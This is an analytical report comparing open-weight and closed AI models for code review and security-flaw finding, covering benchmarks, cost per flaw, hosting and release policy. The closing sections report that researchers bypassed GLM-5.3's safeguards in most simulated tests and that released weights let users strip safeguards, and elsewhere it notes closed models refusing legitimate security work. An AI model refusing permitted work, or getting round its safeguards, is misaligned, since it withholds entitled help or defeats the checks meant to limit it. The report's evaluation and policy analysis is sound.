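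These figures count reports, and nobody checked how many were correct. A model could lead the table by raising more false alarms or by calling more of its findings critical. Laguna M.1 called 28% of its findings critical. GPT-5.6 Sol reported more problems per review than any other model but called only 2% of them critical. As Kondrashov acknowledges, the table can't rank the models by accuracy.

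Customers also chose their own models, so different models reviewed different code, which may have affected the results. In the two GLM 5.2 rows, reviews through one route produced twice as many critical findings as reviews through the other, although both used a model of the same name. "Latest version" can come to refer to a newer release, but differences between the customers and their projects are at least as likely a cause.

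Closed models reported about twice as many security findings per review as open ones (0.067 against 0.034). Most of that difference came from GPT-5.6 Sol, and without it the closed average falls to 0.042. A buyer who wanted security findings would have learned more from Sol's own record than from whether its weights were open.

### When changing the model makes little difference

The harness affects these rankings, as it does in security work. Zhang and colleagues at Martian built a review agent with code search, automatic checks and 11 specialised sub-agents, and ran it with three combinations of models. GPT-5.5 directed the work in two of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the third, with GPT-5.4 mini or Claude Haiku 4.5 as the sub-agents. Each combination found 48 of 137 known bugs, though not the same 48, and the costs ranged from $87 to $491.

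In a simpler harness that sends the change to a model once, recall varied by 15 points across four models and precision by 30. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the first harness determined how many bugs the models could find because it controlled what they could look up. Precision in that harness was about 16%, well below the 44.5% median for commercial tools, so the models might not have tied in a better one. The experiment also doesn't show that a small model could do the whole job, because a relatively expensive model directed the work each time.

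*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the harness greatly changed a single model's score. On the same 200 pull requests, Claude Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 25.1% in the paper's own harness and 11.6% in Anthropic's Claude Code. That difference of 13.5 points is almost as large as the one between the best and worst models in Factory's ranking. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which publishes the higher-scoring harness.

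The length of a pull request has an even larger effect. Across the 15 tools in Martian's production data, average F1 was 62.5% for changes of up to 50 lines and 34.8% for those of 1,000 lines or more, mostly because recall fell from 59.9% to 26.0%. If two models are tested on changes of different lengths, that difference alone could easily reverse their ranking.

### Models of known size

Few of these rankings include several models whose sizes are public. Qodo's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super is Closing the Gap for Open-Source Models* compares six open models with three closed ones in Qodo's own review product, and the closed models took the top three places.

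| Open model | Total parameters | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 230 billion | 63.5% | 49.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 73.4% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 66.4% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 116.8 billion | 46.9% | not given |

The largest of these open models had the lowest of the three published F1 scores. Nemotron and GPT-OSS-120B are almost the same size, but their precision differs by 26 points. Three F1 scores are too few for a useful correlation. Qodo also belongs to a startup programme run by NVIDIA, which makes Nemotron.

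*Benchmarking LLMs for Fine-Grained Code Review with Enriched Context in Practice* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ContextCRBench, which splits a review into three tasks: deciding whether a code change needs more work, picking out the faulty line, and writing a comment. The first column of scores below is F1 for the first task, the second is how often the model's first guess at the line was right, and the third measures how far its comment's wording overlapped with the human reviewer's. The models saw only the changed code.

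| Model | Weights | Parameters | Needs work? | Faulty line | Comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | undisclosed | 59.5 | 17.6% | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o | closed | undisclosed | 30.0 | 15.8% | 12.1 |
| GPT-4 | closed | undisclosed | 27.0 | 16.5% | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | closed | undisclosed | 27.7 | 15.7% | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | open | 32 billion | 21.5 | 24.1% | 11.6 |
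| Codestral | open | 22 billion | 53.7 | 17.6% | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | open | 14 billion | 53.2 | 13.7% | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | open | 7 billion | 33.8 | 24.8% | 9.9 |

Among the four open models, the rank correlation between size and score is −0.2 on the first task, −0.2 on the second and 0.8 on the third. With only four models, a correlation of at least 0.8 occurs by chance one time in six.

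The tasks also limit what can be concluded from the scores. In the first, half the cases needed work, but no model was right more than 46% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The third is scored by word overlap, which Zheng and colleagues found agrees poorly with human judgement of review comments. The second is the most meaningful, and the 7-billion-parameter model did best on it with its first guess. When Hu and colleagues allowed ten guesses, the 32-billion-parameter model led it by 66.9% to 55.4%. All eight models date from 2023 to January 2025.

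The clearest recent evidence on models under 40 billion parameters comes from *CR-Bench-v2*, published in November 2026 by Pereira, Sinha and colleagues at Nutanix, a software company. They took 174 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, found the pull request that had introduced each bug, and asked GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS-20B to review those pull requests. They tested each model in two harnesses, one that made a single request and one in which the model criticised and revised its own review. Three judges from different companies scored the results.

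In each harness, both GPT-5 models found more of the bugs than either small open model. With self-criticism, GPT-5 mini found 33.7% and GPT-5.2 found 33.0%. GPT-OSS-20B found less than 8.1% with a single request, and self-criticism added 6.3 points, which kept it below 15%. With a single request, Gemma 4 31B found more bugs than GPT-OSS-20B but fewer than GPT-5 mini. The GPT-5 models found nearly half of the most severe bugs and about a quarter of the moderate ones, while the small open models did no better on severe bugs than on others.

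OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, found about as many bugs as GPT-5.2, but the share of its comments that the judges considered useful was 17 percentage points lower, so developers would have had to read more poor comments for each bug found. A closed commercial product isn't always better than a small open model. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the bugs, although 78% of its comments were useful.

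The gap between GPT-OSS-20B and the GPT-5 models is too wide to be luck, but reviewing skill may not explain all of it. The bugs come from well-known Python projects, and Zhang and colleagues note that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified because leading models could reproduce its fixes word for word. Larger models memorize more, so some of their lead may come from bug reports in their training data.

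Pereira and colleagues also used the small models as released, without training them for code review. Li and colleagues cite an earlier project, MelcotCR, where such training let a 14-billion-parameter model match one with 671 billion.

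## Choosing between an open and a closed model

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that open-weight models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, and found a gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch estimated the lag at three months.

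Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

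Both estimates are for the best open-weight models, which are mostly very large. The most useful figure for small models is older, from August 2025, when Epoch AI found that models that can run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The largest models in that comparison had about 33 billion parameters. Epoch warned that small open models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

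### Why the average says little about one task

GLM 5.2, an open model that Zhipu released in June 2026, was four, six or seven months behind closed models, depending on the test. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found it similar to a closed model from December 2025 overall, and to one from February 2026 in cybersecurity. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, CAISI's British counterpart, AISI, found that GLM 5.2 did about as well as a model from February 2026 on 70 short security tasks, but got about as far as one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks.

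The lag also depends on whether model developers could have seen the test. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public data and 8 to 10 months on those with private data. The two groups may also test different skills, which could explain some of the difference. But a company's own code is more like a private benchmark, since no model developer could have tuned a model to it.

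A buyer also can't use the average four-month gap between open and closed models to predict how many flaws a model will find. On Semgrep's access-control benchmark, GLM 5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on both recall and precision, but its recall was less than half that of Claude Opus 5.

### What each flaw costs to find

According to Semgrep's published costs, a run of GLM 5.2 cost $4.29 and found about 23 of the benchmark's 144 real flaws (16.0% recall) in 28 reports. A run of Claude Opus 5 cost $22.23 and found about 55 (38.2%) in 72 reports. These counts assume that the published rates apply to all 144 flaws.

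GLM 5.2, per flaw: $4.29 ÷ 23 ≈ $0.19

Claude Opus 5, per flaw: $22.23 ÷ 55 ≈ $0.40

Each additional flaw from Opus 5: ($22.23 − $4.29) ÷ (55 − 23) ≈ $0.56

The open model costs half as much per flaw, but 56 cents is little to pay for another real access-control flaw. The larger expense is having an engineer check the reports. Suppose each check takes half an hour and costs $50. The table also includes GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper closed model from the same benchmark.

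| Model | Flaws found | Reports | Model cost | Checking cost | Total per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 (open) | 23 | 28 | $4.29 | $1,400 | $61 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (closed) | 42 | 51 | $2.84 | $2,550 | $61 |
| Claude Opus 5 (closed) | 55 | 72 | $22.23 | $3,600 | $66 |

The model now accounts for less than 1% of the total cost in every row. If GLM 5.2 were free, the company would save about $4 out of $1,404. With checking included, each additional flaw that Opus 5 finds costs about $69, so Opus 5 is the better choice if missing a flaw would cost the company more than that. A flaw that exposes customers' records usually costs far more. Terra also costs less than GLM 5.2, the open model, and has higher recall and precision.

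The counts are approximate. Semgrep's figure of $0.23 per flaw for GLM 5.2 implies 19 flaws, not 23, so some runs may have covered fewer labelled flaws than others. This could change the comparison between models, but it wouldn't make the model's price important. Opus 5's price would equal the cost of checking only if each check cost about 31 cents, which is feasible for software but not for an engineer.

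The model's price can matter more when a company scans often. Scanning the same code 200 times a year would cost $858 with GLM 5.2 or $4,446 with Opus 5. If the company's harness hides reports that an engineer has already dealt with, the cost of checking reports won't rise nearly as fast as the cost of scanning.

The difference can look much bigger in prices per token. Kilo, which sells access to both closed and open models, reported a 16-fold gap in price per token between them. But its customers used different models on different code, and two models may need different numbers of tokens for the same job.

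AISI made a fairer comparison by using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, 2.5 times as much as GLM 5.2 at $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4-Pro at $0.28. For a fixed 100 million tokens in AISI's simulated attacks, the Claude models cost about 1.8 and 71 times as much, respectively. DeepSeek's price advantage was smaller per task than per token, probably because it used more tokens, though the mix of input and output tokens may also have differed.

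### What performance scores leave out

Some requirements determine the choice regardless of scores. If a contract forbids source code from leaving the company's premises, the company needs a model it can run there, which in practice means an open-weight one. An open-weight model meets this requirement only if the company runs it on its premises, since using GLM 5.2 through Zhipu's service or another host still sends the code to an outsider.

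Private hosting requires hardware and staff. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so its weights would take up 160 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. They would fill two 80 GB GPUs and leave no room for the code under review. A small model on a $2,500 graphics card is much easier to host, and the card costs as much as checking 50 reports. Someone still has to keep the system running, and the hardware costs the same when idle, whereas users of a hosted model pay only for what they use.

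Speed matters most in pull request reviews, because developers may be waiting for them. Small models have an advantage, but a large open model on a few shared GPUs could easily be slower than a closed one. Buyers should also read the licence. Anyone can download GLM-5 or Gemma 4 31B, but Epoch AI classifies GLM-5 as unrestricted and Gemma 4 31B as restricted in use.

A company with a copy of a model's weights can keep using the same version indefinitely, which is valuable because newer versions sometimes do worse. On Semgrep's benchmark, recall fell from 16.0% for GLM 5.2 to 11.7% for GLM-5.3, and from 23.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 14.3% for Opus 4.8. A company with its own copy of GLM 5.2 can keep using it, but a Claude customer can stay with Opus 4.7 only until Anthropic retires it.

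Closed services may also refuse legitimate security work, and OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their most cyber-capable models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused one request in eight in Moonshot's test. At that rate, a model that would otherwise find 40% of flaws would find only 35%. Open-weight models can refuse too. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task in AISI's tests, most often in reverse engineering, though the tests were largely unimpeded.

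A closed model can also become unavailable at short notice. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, so teams that relied on either model lost access to it for 19 days. Downloaded weights would have kept working. A company that prefers a closed model can limit this risk by keeping a tested open-weight model in reserve.

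### Using a cheap model first

A company can also use both kinds of model. In routing, a cheap model tries every case and a stronger one takes the cases that the cheap model can't handle. If the cheap model costs c per case, the strong one costs C, and a share r of cases goes to the strong model, the average cost per case is:

c + r × C

Running a cheaper model first and a stronger one only when needed costs less than using the stronger model for everything if r < 1 − c/C, where r is the share of tasks that need the stronger model, and c and C are the cheaper and stronger models' prices per task. At AISI's prices, GLM 5.2 backed by Opus 4.6 saves money as long as fewer than 60% of tasks need Opus. If 30% do, the average cost is $6.12 + 0.3 × $15.17 ≈ $10.67 per task, a saving of 30%. At the same rate, DeepSeek V4-Pro backed by Opus 4.5 would save 68%. Real savings would probably be smaller,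 because AISI's prices come from tasks that both models solved every time, and tasks that need the stronger model are likely to be harder and use more tokens.

Routing also depends on detecting when the cheap model has failed. The harness can pass a task on to the stronger model if the cheap model's patch fails its tests, but it gets no sign of failure if the cheap model overlooks a flaw and reports no problems. The harness can reduce this problem by sending certain code, such as anything that handles passwords, straight to the stronger model.

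Another approach is to have the stronger model check the cheap model's reports. This can't recover missed flaws, but it can spare engineers some false alarms, so it is most valuable when the cheap model raises many of them. For GLM 5.2 on Semgrep's benchmark, with about 5 false alarms in 28 reports, even a perfect check would save only $250 of an engineer's time. In the independent rerun of nano-analyzer, where 29 of 30 accepted reports were false, it would save $1,450.

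Routing tasks by length is simpler. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggests that either kind of model can do tasks that take less than eight hours. Mozilla advocates open models, and its rule is too generous for work that has to be right, because the time horizon it cites for Opus 4.6 is the task length at which the model succeeds only half the time. The dividing line will also move. The newsletter Interconnects points out that the cost of a task drops sharply once a permissively licensed open model can do it, while the best closed models move on to more valuable work.

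### Testing models on the company's own code

A buyer can learn more from a modest test on its own code than from any published ranking. The test could work like this:

1. Collect past bugs and the code changes that introduced them. Add changes that reviewers accepted and that have caused no known problems since. With 100 bugs, a measured recall of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. With 30 bugs, the margin is about 18 points.
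2. Run every model in the harness that the company plans to use, with the same prompt. Choose the reasoning effort that the company would pay for in practice.
3. Run each model at least three times on every case, and look at the individual runs as well as the average.
4. Record recall on the flawed changes and the false-alarm rate on the sound ones.
5. Add up the cost of the model, the checks and the missed flaws. Include the hardware and staff for any model the company would host itself.
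6. Repeat the test before switching to a new version.

The false-alarm rate is needed because flaws are usually rarer in real changes than in a test set, which lowers precision. A model that catches 40% of flaws and wrongly flags 2% of sound changes has a precision of 95% if half the changes are flawed, but only 51% if 5% are.

When two models review the same cases, only the cases on which they disagree help show which is better. Suppose both find the same 30 of 100 bugs, the first alone finds another 12, and the second alone finds another 4. The first model leads by 42 to 34, but two equally good models would split 16 disagreements at least that unevenly about 8% of the time. The buyer could reasonably prefer the first model, but if the second is much cheaper or easier to host, it would be better to test more cases before deciding.

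### What restricting a frontier model withholds

Comparing small open models with large closed ones is also relevant to whether developers should restrict their strongest models. A restriction achieves little if anyone can download a model with the same skill, so the answer depends on which skill the restriction is meant to withhold.

Restricting access to a closed model now seems to withhold little ability to find flaws. Small open-weight models can recognise some of the flaws that Anthropic showcased, at least in an isolated function. Among large models, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a vulnerability-detection benchmark, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Zhipu's own figures. The gap is still wide in building working attacks. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding,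 Cybersecurity*.

Anthropic argues that restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders valuable time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before similarly capable models became widely available. About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, they concluded that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic has an interest in defending its decision, but AISI also describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 is 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models, somewhat longer than Epoch's general average of four months.

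A head start helps defenders only if they fix the flaws they find. By late May, fewer than 1% of the candidate flaws reported by Anthropic's model had become published advisories. Some fixes may not have had an advisory yet, but people evidently couldn't check and repair flaws as fast as the model reported them. Restricting the model for longer would help most if defenders also had more people to do that work.

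Critics of restricted release argue that it keeps useful tools from defenders. When it launched GLM-5.3, Zhipu said that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams (reported by Baptista and Chen for Reuters). Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. This is a good argument for wider access to tools that find flaws, but a weaker one for releasing a model that is also much better at building attacks.

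Restricted access is also easier to reverse than publishing weights. A developer can widen access later, as OpenAI did when it made GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive, but it can't recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards. Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks for safety testing, but Fasano and colleagues still bypassed the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. These risks favour starting with restricted access for a model that is well ahead at building attacks, even if the restriction lasts only a few months and smaller models can already find some of the same flaws.
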